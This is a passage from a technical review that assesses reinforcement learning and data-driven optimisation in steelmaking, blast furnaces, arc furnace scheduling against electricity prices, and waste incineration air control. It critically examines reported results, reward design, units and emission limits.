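The plant trial ran in advisory mode. The system read the plant's measurements and displayed a recommended action, a development engineer evaluated it, and operators could choose a different action. The developers also kept changing the system during the trial. They made the rewards stricter, added steel mass and grade to the state, divided the dissolved oxygen range into finer intervals, and raised the maximum aluminium addition, which had been 50 kilograms.

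The recommendation matched the operator's action 69.23% of the time. The paper's abstract presents the other 30.76% as cases in which the system had a better option, but the body of the paper reports this figure only as the rate of disagreement. A reviewer asked how anyone could know that a recommendation was right when the operator had done something else. According to the journal's peer-review record, Andreiana and colleagues answered that the process engineer who led the testing had estimated the outcomes with an external model and concluded that most of these heats would have ended perfectly. This is informed judgement, but it comes from someone closely involved in the project, and nobody carried out the recommendations to check it.

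Agreement between the system and the operators is also ambiguous, because the system may have learned to copy the operators or they may have followed its recommendations. It can produce savings only if they followed them.

The paper reports that heats rejected for wrong composition fell by 4% and that 83.33% of heats ended on or slightly above the target temperature. SSAB estimated that carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 2%, energy use by 0.5% and costs by 1.5%. According to the review record, the authors added these estimates after reviewers asked for figures. The paper gives neither the number of heats in the trial nor the earlier share that met the temperature target. The sample may have been very small, since 9 out of 13 gives 69.23% and 5 out of 6 gives 83.33%, but larger numbers would also fit.

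The case does show that a plant's ordinary records can produce mostly sensible advice. Its evidence for the savings is weak.

### A continuous policy for smelting

A table is poorly suited to processes such as oxygen blowing, in which the settings vary continuously and the steel changes from minute to minute. *A Novel Dynamic Operation Optimization Method Based on Multiobjective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Tang and Zhao, 2024) uses DDPG, whose actor network can output any value within a range. The method chooses operating parameters to bring the indices of the smelting process close to their desired values. Earlier methods worked well for the endpoint, the final condition of the steel, but Liu and colleagues consider the course of the smelt harder to optimise because of the high temperatures and complex reactions.

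In a converter, for example, the state could consist of the oxygen blown so far, the lance height and the off-gas composition. The actions could be the next oxygen flow and lance height, and the target indices could be carbon and temperature. A simple reward would then be

r = −w₁·|carbon − target|/c₀ − w₂·|temperature − target|/T₀

where c₀ and T₀ scale the two errors. Suppose the carbon is already on target and the steel is 20 degrees too cold. Blowing more oxygen improves the second term and worsens the first, so the weights decide whether the policy does it. A good critic would have helped earlier, by giving a low value to the states that lead to this choice. (The formula is only an illustration. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues give the aim of matching several indices but not the way the reward combines them.)

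What distinguishes their method from ordinary DDPG is the construction of the actor and the critic, for which they developed an "energy-informed restricted Boltzmann machine". A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h, which capture patterns in the data. It assigns every combination of values an energy, in the standard form

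E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ

where a, b and w are learned. The term comes from statistical physics and does not mean the plant's fuel consumption. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so low energy means that the combination is likely. "Restricted" means that there are no connections within a layer, which makes the calculations much easier.

If the visible units hold both a state s and an action a, the network can also score actions. Summing over the hidden units gives the free energy

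F(s, a) = −log Σₕ exp(−E(s, a, h))

and the probability of an action in that state is

P(a | s) = exp(−F(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−F(s, a′))

In the textbook construction, three oxygen settings with free energies of 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Liu and colleagues use their own version, which provides a posterior probability for each action to guide training in each state. These probabilities let the learner concentrate on plausible settings, whereas the random noise of ordinary DDPG can make it spend a lot of time on settings that no steelmaker would consider.

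Liu and colleagues also describe the method as physically interpretable. An engineer can inspect a probability more easily than a bare output, but a network that has learned from production records may give an action a high probability because operators often chose it, even if another action would be better.

### What "multiobjective" refers to

In the abstract, the multiobjective search concerns the design of the neural networks, although the title suggests a controller that trades process goals against one another on a Pareto front. An evolutionary algorithm varies the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers and units) and looks for networks that are both accurate and simple.

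These two aims conflict because a larger network can usually fit the data better. Suppose the search finds networks with 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 weights and prediction errors of 8%, 3% and 2.8%. None dominates another, because each larger network has a lower error. Moving from the smallest network to the middle one cuts the error by 5 percentage points, while moving from the middle one to the largest cuts it by only 0.2 points and makes the network ten times larger. The middle network is at the knee of the front, where the curve bends most sharply. Liu and colleagues designed a strategy for picking such a solution automatically.

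The search is useful because it replaces much of the guesswork about network size, but the plant manager can't use it to choose between, say, less phosphorus and a longer-lasting lining. It produces a front of networks, and an operator using the selected network still has a single policy, with whatever compromise is built into its reward.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on real data from a steelmaking process. They report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with and could meet the specified quality of the molten steel. Production data make the test more realistic than an invented benchmark, but it is not a trial of the controller on a running furnace. The records contain only the results of the operators' actions. If the policy would have blown 5% more oxygen in the sixth minute, researchers have to estimate the result with a model or from similar heats. These estimates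 are most reliable when the policy acts much as the operators did, but that is also when it can improve least on their results.

### Blast furnaces: searching for better settings

A blast furnace takes hours to respond to changes, and coke loaded at the top takes hours to reach the hottest zone. Researchers therefore often look for good steady settings, using a surrogate model in place of the furnace.

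In *Optimization of ironmaking blast furnace operations using an integrated mathematical model*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues started from a detailed physical simulation, which would be slow to run for every candidate. They varied the coal rate, the oxygen enrichment, the blast temperature and the size of the central opening in the layers of ore and coke. They chose which combinations to run with an orthogonal design, in which each level of a setting occurs equally often with each level of the others. With three levels for each of four settings, for example, 9 runs can replace the 81 needed to try every combination, although so few runs cannot separate all the interactions between settings. They then fitted formulas to the results and ran the multiobjective optimisation on those formulas.

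A surrogate can also be built from plant data. *Hybrid-Model-Based Intelligent Optimization of Ironmaking Process* combines deep learning with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search. The genetic algorithm proposes sets of operating values, and each set is scored using the model's predictions. The goals include production rate, economic benefit and gas emissions.

Such a search looks for the settings with the best predictions, and these include settings for which the model is too optimistic. A model trained on plant records can also get cause and effect wrong. Operators add coke when the furnace is getting cold, so high coke and low temperature often occur together in the data. A model that learned only this correlation could recommend using less coke to warm the furnace. Physical simulations avoid this mistake but have other errors.

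An operator also needs to know how to respond when the furnace starts to cool, which good steady settings do not cover. The response is a sequence of decisions with delayed effects, so it suits reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Blast Furnace Ironmaking Operation* (2024) addresses this problem, citing slow responses, uncertain ore and the need for continuous decisions. Safety requirements rule out learning by trial and error on the furnace. The paper also accounts for partial observation, where the controller has data on only some of what determines the furnace's behaviour.

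One way to make up for the shortage of safe experience is to combine records with simulation. *Computer system and method for providing operating instructions* (Shokart, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese patent of the plant builder Paul Wurth, describes a design that does this.

1. A neural network converts records from several blast furnaces into a common form, because furnaces differ in size, materials and way of operating.
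2. A physical simulation generates data for chosen control actions.
3. Another network transfers features of the real records to the simulated data, so that the two can be used together.
4. The reinforcement learning model trains on both, and a search algorithm uses the rewards to decide what to simulate next.

The goals are to reduce fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, extend the blast furnace's life, and keep the quantity and quality of the iron stable. Experts weight these goals to form a single objective. Most of the carbon in the fuel ends up as carbon dioxide, so giving fuel use and emissions separate weights may count nearly the same thing twice.

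The model recommends settings such as coal injection, blast flow, oxygen enrichment and coke rate. These go to an operator as guidance or directly to the heat controller, depending on the plant's level of automation. If the result of an action scores below a threshold, the system simulates alternatives and retrains. The patent describes a design but reports no results from a plant.

### What steelworks run in 2026

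Older systems controlled furnace heat automatically without reinforcement learning. *Application of AI techniques to blast furnace operations* describes an expert system at the Mizushima works in Japan that advised operators and automatically set the blast temperature of the No. 3 furnace.

The boldest claims about a recent system concern one at Baogang, a steelmaker in Inner Mongolia. The journalist 蔡 (2026) reported in June 2026, in *内蒙古首个AI炼钢项目在包钢投用*, that the company had put an AI model into service on its No. 1 converter. Experienced steelworkers label images of the flame at the converter's mouth, frame by frame. From these and other data, the system learns to recognise the state of the blow, predict the final carbon content and temperature, and regulate the oxygen supply and lance position. *在包头，AI可以炼钢了！你敢信？* (2026), from the local news service i包头, adds that the system uses the off-gas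 composition. Baogang chose the No. 1 converter, which is old and has the most complex raw materials, because it reasoned that a system that works there should work on the others.

Baogang reports that over 92% of heats now hit both the carbon and the temperature target. It also reports a 6% gain in efficiency, 1.5% lower costs per tonne and 8% lower carbon emissions per tonne. None of the articles gives the width of the target ranges, so the 92% cannot be compared with rates at other plants, such as the 83.33% at Raahe. The 8% cut in emissions presumably refers to the converter stage alone. The industry's average is about 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and 8% of that is roughly 150 kilograms, about as much as all the carbon in a tonne of hot metal would produce. Better control of the blow could hardly save that much.

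Reports differ on how autonomous the system is. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), published at the end of July, calls it "fully closed-loop" and describes a move from manual judgement to autonomous control by algorithms. The headline of 蔡's article makes a similar claim, but the text describes a system that helps operators make more good steel. A steelworker interviewed by i包头 also speaks of AI-assisted operation. These descriptions are compatible if the software adjusts the lance while operators supervise and deal with exceptions. Whether the loop is closed depends on whether a person approves the changes and what happens when a prediction is wrong, and none of the reporters explains either.

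Xinhua also reports that hit rates rose by more than 15% and that the average cycle became 1.5 minutes shorter. If 92% is the new hit rate, the old one was about 80% (if the increase is relative) or about 77% (if it is in percentage points). Either would be a substantial gain, since a missed target usually means more blowing or a correction in the ladle.

Nanjing Steel reportedly uses its blast furnace model mainly for forecasting. *大模型“进”高炉，老行当“炼”出新精彩* (周 and 王, 2026) describes the model, Yuanye, which uses data from more than a thousand sensors in the furnace to predict the temperature trend over the next two hours, with an accuracy steadily above 90%. Operators previously had to wait for the iron to come out to learn its quality, and the forecast now gives them time to change the coal or the blast. The share of top-grade hot metal reportedly rose from 80% to 99%, and costs reportedly fell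 by 200 yuan per tonne of iron.

None of these reports on Baogang or Nanjing Steel mentions reinforcement learning. Learning from labelled flame images is supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and temperature forecasting normally is too. The reports don't disclose the method that adjusts Baogang's lance. The accuracy of Nanjing's forecasts is also hard to judge without a baseline. If the temperature trend is steady nine times out of ten, always forecasting "no change" would be 90% accurate but would miss every change that operators needed to be warned about.

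## Steelmaking: scheduling furnaces against electricity prices

An electric arc furnace melts scrap steel in batches called heats, and the cost of each heat depends on the electricity price when it runs. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch* (Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) models a plant in which melting 80 tonnes takes 34.8 megawatt-hours. Moving that heat from an hour when electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour to one when it costs $30 saves $1,740.

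A scheduler decides when each heat starts and on which furnace. Other controllers still run the arc and hold the temperatures, and the interlocks stay in place, so a bad schedule wastes money and time before it endangers any equipment. ABB's *How to automatically optimize production schedule against electricity costs* points out that steel cools during every delay in a melt shop and then needs reheating. In the plant that Paizulamu and colleagues modelled, steel may wait no more than 10 minutes between stages, so nearly all the waiting for cheap power has to happen before melting starts.

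The established method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). It describes the plant with linear equations in which some variables must be whole numbers, for instance 1 if heat 7 starts melting at 14:15 and 0 if not. Given enough time, a solver can find a schedule and prove that no cheaper one exists for that model. How well a learned scheduler compares with MILP depends heavily on how much of the future each method can take into account.

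### One day in a three-stage plant

Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of a Steel Plant*, simulated a plant with two arc furnaces, two vessels that remove carbon with argon and oxygen, and two ladle furnaces. They left out casting. The plant had to finish 12 or 24 heats in a day of 96 slots of 15 minutes, at British wholesale prices and with its own wind turbines. The cost of each slot was

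cost = price × max(0, consumption − wind power)

so production that the wind covered was free, and the plant could not sell any surplus. The plant data came from Castro, Sun and Harjunkoski, in *Resource-task network formulations for industrial demand side management of a steel plant*, who had found that more accurate MILP models took longer to solve.

Shah and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy receives observations instead of the full state. They do so because a neural network needs an input of fixed size, while the full state includes the whole schedule so far, which grows during the day. Missing sensors are the more usual reason, but here the plant's computers record everything that has happened. The policy receives a window of recent observations, each with 17 numbers. Five describe each of the three stages (the heat, its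 processing time, its start, its end and the unit used), and the other two are the electricity price and the wind power. The price for the next step is included because the market fixes it shortly in advance.

An attention mechanism then picks out what matters in the window. For each stage, the network turns every observation into three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and computes

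Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

where the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of the values. An entry about a heat that is about to leave the furnace can thus count for more than one about a heat that left hours ago. Prices and wind power bypass this step and join its output in the next layers, which choose an action for each of the six units.

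### Choosing rules instead of heats

The action is a scheduling rule. An arc furnace has nine rules, including "take the heat with the shortest processing time", "take the heat that uses the most energy", "take the heat due soonest" and "do nothing". The carbon-removal vessels have eleven rules and the ladle furnaces have nine.

Before applying a rule, the program lists the heats that the unit can currently process. It excludes heats that have already passed through the stage or have not reached it, and it lists none if the unit is busy. It also checks the limits on transfer time between stages. Because the rule selects only from this list, even a poor policy cannot put two heats in one furnace, though it may waste money. The list cannot enforce the requirement to finish every heat by the end of the day, because whether the policy will meet it cannot be determined from a single step. Shah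 and colleagues enforce this requirement with a penalty. The policies they tested satisfied all the constraints in all 500 simulated days.

They also trained policies that chose heats directly. With 12 heats, the final costs were almost equal, at £29,090 for direct choice and £29,110 for rules, but the rules needed an average of 55,800 policy evaluations to reach their best result, against 94,200 for direct choice. With 24 heats, the rules were quicker to learn and cheaper. The rules also performed better when the test included uncertainty that was absent from training.

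Always following one of six fixed rules cost between £44,670 and £49,310, against £29,140 for the learned policy on the same day. None of the six rules ever waits for a cheaper hour, so the learned policy's option to "do nothing" probably accounts for much of the saving.

### Training without a critic

The training method is evolutionary search, in a form called the separable natural evolution strategy. It uses no value function and no critic. For every weight in the policy network, the algorithm keeps a mean μ and a spread σ, and each round works as follows:

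1. Draw a population of networks, with each weight set to μ + σz, where z is a random number from a normal distribution.
2. Run each network through simulated days and record its average cost, including penalties.
3. Rank the networks and give the cheaper ones a higher score u.
4. Move the mean towards the better networks: μ ← μ + η·σ·Σ u·z, where η is a step size and the sum runs over the population.
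5. Widen or narrow the spread, depending on whether the better networks lay far from the mean or close to it.

The algorithm uses only the total for the day, so it does not have to work out which of many decisions caused a high bill in the evening. However, training requires up to 20 million simulated days, with 1,000 networks each tested on 200 days per round for up to 100 rounds. Smaller populations did worse, with 300 networks giving a cost of £31,900, compared with £29,140 for 1,000 or more.

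Shah and colleagues compared evolutionary search with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that estimates from sampled runs how to change the weights and limits the size of each change. PPO's policies cost £46,970 on average, against £30,250 for evolutionary search. PPO's costs were about the same as those of the fixed rules, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing about waiting for cheap power. Shah and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates of how to change the weights. The result is good evidence that PPO failed with these settings, but weaker evidence that it is unsuited to scheduling, since Paizulamu and colleagues got good results from a modified PPO.

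The benefit of attention is harder to establish. Over five runs each, policies with attention cost an average of £32,210 and policies without it £33,990. But elsewhere the paper reports averages of £29,110 and £30,250 for the same method in the same scenario. Both differ from £32,210 by more than the apparent saving of £1,780 from attention.

### The comparison with MILP

MILP was cheaper in every case. The table gives average electricity costs in thousands of pounds.

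| Case | Learned policy | MILP | Extra cost of learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 heats, exact forecasts | 29.14 | 27.52 | 5.9% |
| 12 heats, forecast errors of 10% | 30.25 | 28.39 | 6.6% |
| 12 heats, forecast errors of 20% | 31.72 | 29.65 | 7.0% |
| 24 heats, forecast errors of 10% | 113.05 | 106.85 | 5.8% |
| 12 heats with more varied processing times, forecast errors of 10% | 22.94 | 20.56 | 11.6% |

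Shah and colleagues describe the gap in the last row as similar to the others, although it is nearly twice as large. The learned policy also cost more on the most expensive days. With 12 heats and errors of 10%, the most expensive tenth of days averaged £33,360, compared with £30,150 under MILP.

MILP did better than the learned policy even in the rows with forecast errors, although it made one schedule from the day-ahead forecast and kept to it, while the policy revised its plan every hour as true prices and wind became known. The errors were random with an average of zero, so an hour that was cheap in the forecast usually remained cheap, and there was little to gain from revising the plan. Updating the MILP schedule every hour would probably have widened the gap.

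The learned policy's advantage is speed. A companion study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of a Steel Plant* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reports times of 0.00005 for an online decision, 180 for training and 72 for solving the MILP, but gives no units. The plant in that study also earned money from spinning reserve, by standing ready to cut its consumption when the grid is short of power. The learned policy earned more from reserve than MILP (£33,120 against £29,100) but spent more on energy, and its net cost was 1.6% higher.

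Such speed has little value when a decision is due every 15 minutes. It would matter more in a comparison with a MILP that plans for hundreds of possible price paths at once, because such a problem can become too large to solve in time. Neither study makes that comparison. The gain from reacting quickly may also be modest. Vaara and Harjunkoski (2026), in *Auxiliary flexibility in an integrated green steel plant*, found that adding intraday trading to day-ahead trading cut total costs by at most about 3%, even with perfect knowledge of prices.

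### When the optimiser looks only three hours ahead

Paizulamu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their simulated plant has three lines, each with an arc furnace, a ladle furnace and a caster, and must complete 54 heats a day. Every five minutes the policy decides which units run and at what power. On 15 days of price and renewable data not used in training, the policy's electricity cost averaged $29,423 a day, against $39,721 for MILP and $57,946 for a fixed production pace. All three methods met the daily target.

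The MILP in this test planned only three hours ahead and re-solved the problem every five minutes. The policy received forecasts for the same three hours, but it had trained on 400 days of data with a reward for meeting the daily target. It could therefore learn when waiting until later in the day is usually better, which the MILP could not calculate from a three-hour window. Shah and colleagues' MILP did not have this limitation because it planned the whole day at once. The 25.9% saving shows the value of looking beyond three hours, and an optimiser with a longer horizon, or with an estimate of what unfinished work is worth at the end of its window, might recover much of it. Speed does not explain the result, because MILP took 9.8 seconds per decision and the policy 0.18 milliseconds, both well within the five-minute interval.

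The policy depended on a restriction that removes impossible actions before it chooses. If the network gives an excluded action a high probability, the program shifts that probability mainly to permitted actions that change the fewest on/off decisions. Without this restriction, the same learner never met the daily target and had a process-loss rate of 72.1%. Its reward still rose during training because it started fewer heats, which reduced both the number lost and the electricity used. The penalties for lost heats and missed production were not enough to teach it to produce steel.

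A reward can also discourage production by overstating a cost. In *Electric Arc Furnaces Scheduling under Electricity Price Volatility with Reinforcement Learning*, Pi, Fan and Xu (2025) used Q-learning to decide when to start three simulated furnaces, using New York electricity prices. The learned policy earned 72.4% more profit than fixed cycles and 89.8% of the profit of a MILP given future prices. To make learning smoother, they spread the $50 cost of starting a furnace over the steps of the cycle, charging 50/k dollars per step. A cycle has 16 steps, so the total charge equals the true cost only when k is 16. The best profit, $87,112, came with k = 13. Profit fell to $60,227 at k = 12 and to zero at k = 11. At k = 11 the total charge is about $73, but a tonne of steel earns only $68 before electricity, so the best policy for that reward is never to start a furnace. An operator would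 have to tune k again whenever steel or scrap prices changed.

### Waiting time against electricity cost

These studies treat money as the main objective and production as a requirement. Pan and Wang, with two colleagues, instead set two objectives for steelmaking and continuous casting: the total time heats spend in the system and the cost of electricity under a tariff that varies by time of day. The two conflict because waiting for cheaper electricity keeps heats in the system longer.

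Shah and colleagues left out casting, which makes scheduling harder. The caster must receive one heat after another without a break, so a delay upstream can interrupt the whole sequence. In Pan and Wang's method, the learned part sets the time a heat must reach the caster, and the earlier times are calculated backwards from it. If a heat must reach the caster at 14:00, and each transfer takes 10 minutes, refining 30 and the converter 40, then refining must start at 13:20 and the converter at 12:30.

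It uses a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, and its actions are scheduling rules related to the cost of power. The network has a separate output branch for each part of a decision, so three choices with five options each need 15 outputs instead of 125. The method also uses one network to select the best next action and another to evaluate it, which reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions.

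From numerical experiments, Pan and Wang report large gains over the comparison algorithms in both solution quality and computing time. Shah and colleagues point out that the comparison did not include MILP. The gains therefore do not show how far the schedules are from the best possible ones.

### Learning to steer a search for oxygen schedules

Steelworks also have to schedule the plants that separate oxygen from air. Converters need oxygen in bursts, but a separation plant runs best at a steady rate, so tanks absorb the difference. Changing the plant's operating mode frequently can match its output more closely to demand and electricity prices, but each change disturbs the plant, so a scheduler has to weigh operating cost against the number of changes. Paizulamu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Che, Zhang and colleagues that applied deep reinforcement learning to oxygen scheduling with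 several objectives.

Reinforcement learning can also guide an evolutionary search for schedules instead of choosing the operating modes itself. Such a search can combine and alter schedules in many ways. Some make large changes, which help early on, and others make small corrections, which help near the end. In a typical design, the state describes the progress of the search, the action is the choice of the next kind of alteration, and the reward is the resulting improvement in the schedules.

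If Pan and Wang's network picks a bad rule, the schedule includes the resulting bad choice. A search guided by a learner wastes some computing time on a bad alteration, but it scores every schedule on a model of the plant and can discard the poor ones. It can also return a Pareto front, from which a manager might choose a schedule that costs 3% more but needs three mode changes instead of eight.

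The disadvantage is that the search must run again for each new plan, so it can't make decisions in milliseconds as a trained policy can. Any gain must come from finding better schedules in the same computing time, and the fairest baseline is the same search with its alterations chosen at random or in fixed proportions.

Among the methods described here, conventional electricity-aware optimisation is closest to everyday use. ABB reports live tests of it in steel production, while the learned arc furnace schedulers have run only in simulation.

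## Waste incineration: choosing air settings that balance combustion and emissions

The waste a city sends to an incinerator varies, so operators adjust the air to suit it. The settings that burn the waste most completely tend to produce more nitrogen oxides. Researchers have looked for good compromises much as they have for blast furnaces, by fitting a surrogate model to plant records and running an evolutionary search on it. This is data-driven optimisation, not reinforcement learning, because the search finds settings for current conditions and does not learn a policy that accounts for how one action affects the next hour.

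### From the hopper to the chimney

A feeder pushes the waste from the hopper onto a moving grate. Once dry, the waste gives off gases that burn above the grate. The coke left behind burns more slowly in the last section until mostly ash remains. The hot gas heats a boiler, whose steam drives a turbine.

The gas also needs cleaning, and *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Application for Optimal Control* describes the usual sequence. The plant sprays urea or ammonia into the gas at 850 to 1,100 °C to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Lime then neutralises the acid gases, activated carbon takes up heavy metals and dioxins, and a bag filter removes the dust.

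The table shows the main adjustments to the fire, as described in *Optimal Control of MSWI Processes Using an RBF-IPOA Strategy* (*Processes*, 2025) and *Hybrid Closed-Loop Control for Flue Gas Oxygen in Municipal Solid Waste Incineration* (2025).

| Adjustment | Purpose | If too low | If too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary air, from below the grate | Oxygen for the burning waste | Incomplete combustion | Cooler furnace, more nitrogen oxides |
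| Secondary air, from above | Mixes and burns the gases | Incomplete combustion, local overheating | More nitrogen oxides |
| Air pressure | Drives the air into the furnace | Slow, weak air flow | Excess temperature, more nitrogen oxides |
| Feed rate | Sets the supply of fuel | Surplus oxygen, wasted energy | Too little oxygen |
| Grate speed | Sets how long the waste stays | Overburning, more nitrogen oxides | Unburned waste in the ash |

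Frequent changes to the feed or the grate disturb the fire, so both studies adjust only the air. How much air the fire needs depends on the waste. In an illustrative calculation in *Hybrid Closed-Loop Control for Flue Gas Oxygen*, waste with 3 megajoules more energy per kilogram lowers the oxygen left in the flue gas from 6% to 4.5% if the air supply stays the same.

### Why carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides conflict

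Carbon burns in two steps, first to carbon monoxide (CO) and then to carbon dioxide (CO₂). The second step needs heat, oxygen, good mixing and enough time. CO remains wherever one of these is missing, so a hot furnace with plenty of oxygen emits little of it.

Plentiful air and high temperatures help burn carbon monoxide (CO), but they also favour the formation of nitrogen oxides (NOₓ). At the temperatures of a grate furnace, most of the NOₓ comes from nitrogen in the waste, although *Optimal Control of MSWI Processes* attributes it to heat making nitrogen and oxygen from the air react. The nitrogen in the waste tends to become NOₓ where oxygen is plentiful and harmless nitrogen gas where it is scarce. Engineers therefore reduce NOₓ by supplying less air, adding the air in stages, or sending some flue gas back into the furnace to dilute the oxygen and lower the temperature. All of these methods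 can leave more CO unburned.

Reducing one pollutant does not always increase the other. A large excess of cold air can cool the furnace so much that CO rises too, and better mixing can burn off CO without extra oxygen. Adjusting a poorly tuned furnace can therefore reduce both pollutants, and the trade-off is unavoidable only on the Pareto front.

### The legal limits

In June 2026 Beijing's environment bureau, 北京市生态环境局, issued its *Emission standard of air pollutants for municipal solid waste incineration*. The standard has applied to new plants since October 2026 and will apply to existing ones from October 2027. The table compares its daily limits with China's national standard and with the European Union's *Air emission limit values for waste incineration plants*, all in milligrams per cubic metre.

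| Daily average | Beijing | China | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen oxides | 60 | 250 | 200 |
| Carbon monoxide | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Hydrogen chloride | 8 | 50 | 10 |

European permits can be stricter than this because *establishing the best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (European Commission, 2019) ties them to what the best available techniques achieve. The US Environmental Protection Agency revised its limits for large plants in March 2026, as Mehta (2026) reports in *EPA Updates 20-Year-Old Incinerator Emissions Rules*.

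A plant could lower any concentration by blowing in extra air, so regulators correct the readings to a standard oxygen content of 11%:

corrected value = measured value × (21 − 11) / (21 − measured oxygen in %)

When corrected to 11% oxygen, an emissions reading of 100 becomes 77 if it was taken at 8% oxygen and 143 if it was taken at 14%. An optimiser that uses uncorrected readings can therefore favour air settings that dilute the flue gas rather than make the waste burn more cleanly.

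The Beijing standard also requires a furnace temperature of at least 850 °C, with the gas staying in the hot zone for at least two seconds. An auxiliary burner must come on if the temperature falls below the minimum. Plants must keep records of every automatic optimisation strategy and adjustment for at least a year.

The new NOₓ limit is demanding. According to the explanatory note to the draft standard, only about 16% of the daily averages at the city's 13 plants in 2024 and 2025 were below 60. That share roughly doubled in early 2026 after the plants ran their gas cleaning more carefully. Spraying ammonia or urea into the furnace removes 40 to 60% of the NOₓ and costs about 2 yuan per tonne of waste. A catalyst further downstream removes 80 to 90% but costs about 20 yuan per tonne. Better air settings can reduce this cost but are unlikely to replace the cleaning.

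### A neural network and a search for three air settings

*Optimal Control of MSWI Processes* chooses the primary air flow, the secondary air flow and the air pressure. Its surrogate model is a radial basis function network, which predicts CO, CO₂ and NOₓ from these three settings and the grate speed. Each of the network's eight hidden units represents a typical operating situation c and responds less the further the current inputs u are from it:

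φ(u) = exp(−‖u − c‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the response fades. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the eight responses. A clustering algorithm places the centres c, an evolutionary search modelled on hunting whales chooses the widths σ, and gradient descent fits the weights.

Every response approaches zero at settings far from all eight centres, and so does the predicted NOₓ. A search that reached such settings would score them as emitting almost no NOₓ. Limits on the settings prevent this only if they keep the search close to the recorded data.

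The search itself imitates hunting pelicans and works as follows:

1. It reads the grate speed and the targets for efficiency and NOₓ.
2. It generates a population of candidate settings within the permitted ranges.
3. The network predicts the three gases for each candidate, and a formula turns the predictions into a score.
4. Each candidate moves towards a better point or away from a worse one, and then tries small changes that shrink from round to round. Occasional long jumps help it to escape from settings that are only locally the best.
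5. When the predictions are close enough to the targets, the settings go to the plant's air controllers.

The score is

F = (1 − NOₓ/NOₓ,max) + η/η_max, with η = CO₂/(CO₂ + CO)

where η is the combustion efficiency and "max" marks the highest value of each quantity. The paper describes its aim as a Pareto-optimal balance, but F is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the search returns a single compromise.

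The only formal constraints are the permitted ranges of the air settings and the grate speed. The paper lists a CO limit among its aims, but CO affects the score only through η. The network does not predict furnace temperature, so the search cannot check the 850 °C minimum. The network's inputs also omit ammonia injection. If the NOₓ sensor is downstream of the injection, the network may wrongly link the air settings to a NOₓ reduction caused by the ammonia.

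### Three hours of data

The network's developers used 12,000 measurements from an incinerator in Beijing, taken one second apart. If the record is continuous, it covers 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is too short to include much variety in the waste. The developers divided the measurements into four blocks of 3,000 and used 2,000 from each for training, 500 for testing and 500 for validation. Conditions change little within a 50-minute block, so this is an easy test.

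Another weakness is that the network's inputs include no earlier settings, although flue gas takes time to respond to a change in air flow. In the illustrative model in *Hybrid Closed-Loop Control for Flue Gas Oxygen*, oxygen starts to respond after 10 seconds and takes another 30 seconds to complete about two-thirds of its change. After every adjustment, the network therefore matches the new air flow with gases that the old air flow produced.

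The network predicted all three gases more accurately than versions whose widths were set by the ordinary whale algorithm or by a similar one modelled on grey wolves. The modified pelican search reached a slightly higher score than the original. The last test compared the new method with the plant's existing control, using 10,000 measurements and four grate speeds. When the grate speed and the targets changed after about 300 seconds, the new method settled sooner, with less overshoot and a smaller remaining error.

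The paper does not describe a trial on the running plant, so the results for the new settings must come from a model. If that model was the network, the test could not reveal the network's errors.

### What the efficiency formula measures

The study reports an efficiency of 83 to 86%. With 10% CO₂ in the flue gas, an efficiency of 85% would mean almost 1.8% CO, or about 22,000 milligrams per cubic metre. The national daily limit is 80, so no plant could operate at that level. The calculation most likely mixes units. With CO₂ in per cent and CO in milligrams per cubic metre, 10/(10 + 1.8) also gives 85%, and 1.8 milligrams of CO per cubic metre would indicate a very clean furnace. The reported NOₓ concentration of 7 to 9% can't be a share of the flue gas either.

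The units determine how much influence CO has on the search. Suppose they are consistent, the gas contains 10% CO₂, and CO doubles from 50 to 100 parts per million. This is a rise from about 63 to 125 milligrams per cubic metre, which exceeds the national hourly limit of 100. Yet the efficiency falls only from 99.95% to 99.90%, and F falls by 0.0005. If NOₓ,max is 250, a NOₓ reduction of 0.125 milligrams per cubic metre offsets that, so the search would in effect minimise NOₓ alone.

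Mixed units cause the opposite problem. If CO rises from 1 to 2 milligrams, the calculated efficiency drops from 91% to 83%, and NOₓ would have to fall by about 19 milligrams to compensate. The search would favor settings that emit considerably more NOₓ to remove a harmless trace of CO.

An engineer would not deliberately choose either balance. A better method would score CO directly as a fraction of its legal limit, or exclude every candidate whose predicted CO exceeds that limit.

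### More pollutants, steam and reagents

Cui, Meng and Qiao, at Beijing University of Technology, had earlier used a particle swarm to set the air flows for the same two goals. In this evolutionary search, each candidate moves partly towards the best points found so far. Their colleagues have since extended the approach to more of the plant.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) combined several pollutants into one index and searched for the Pareto front between that index and combustion efficiency. They then used rules taken from experienced operators to select a point on the front, which gives the plant's preferences a clearer role than an equal-weight sum does. On recorded data, the index fell by 1.82% and efficiency rose by 2.38%. They also ran the software on a hardware-in-the-loop platform, where real control equipment operates a simulated plant. This can expose faults in communication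 and timing, but it does little to test whether the model of the fire is right.

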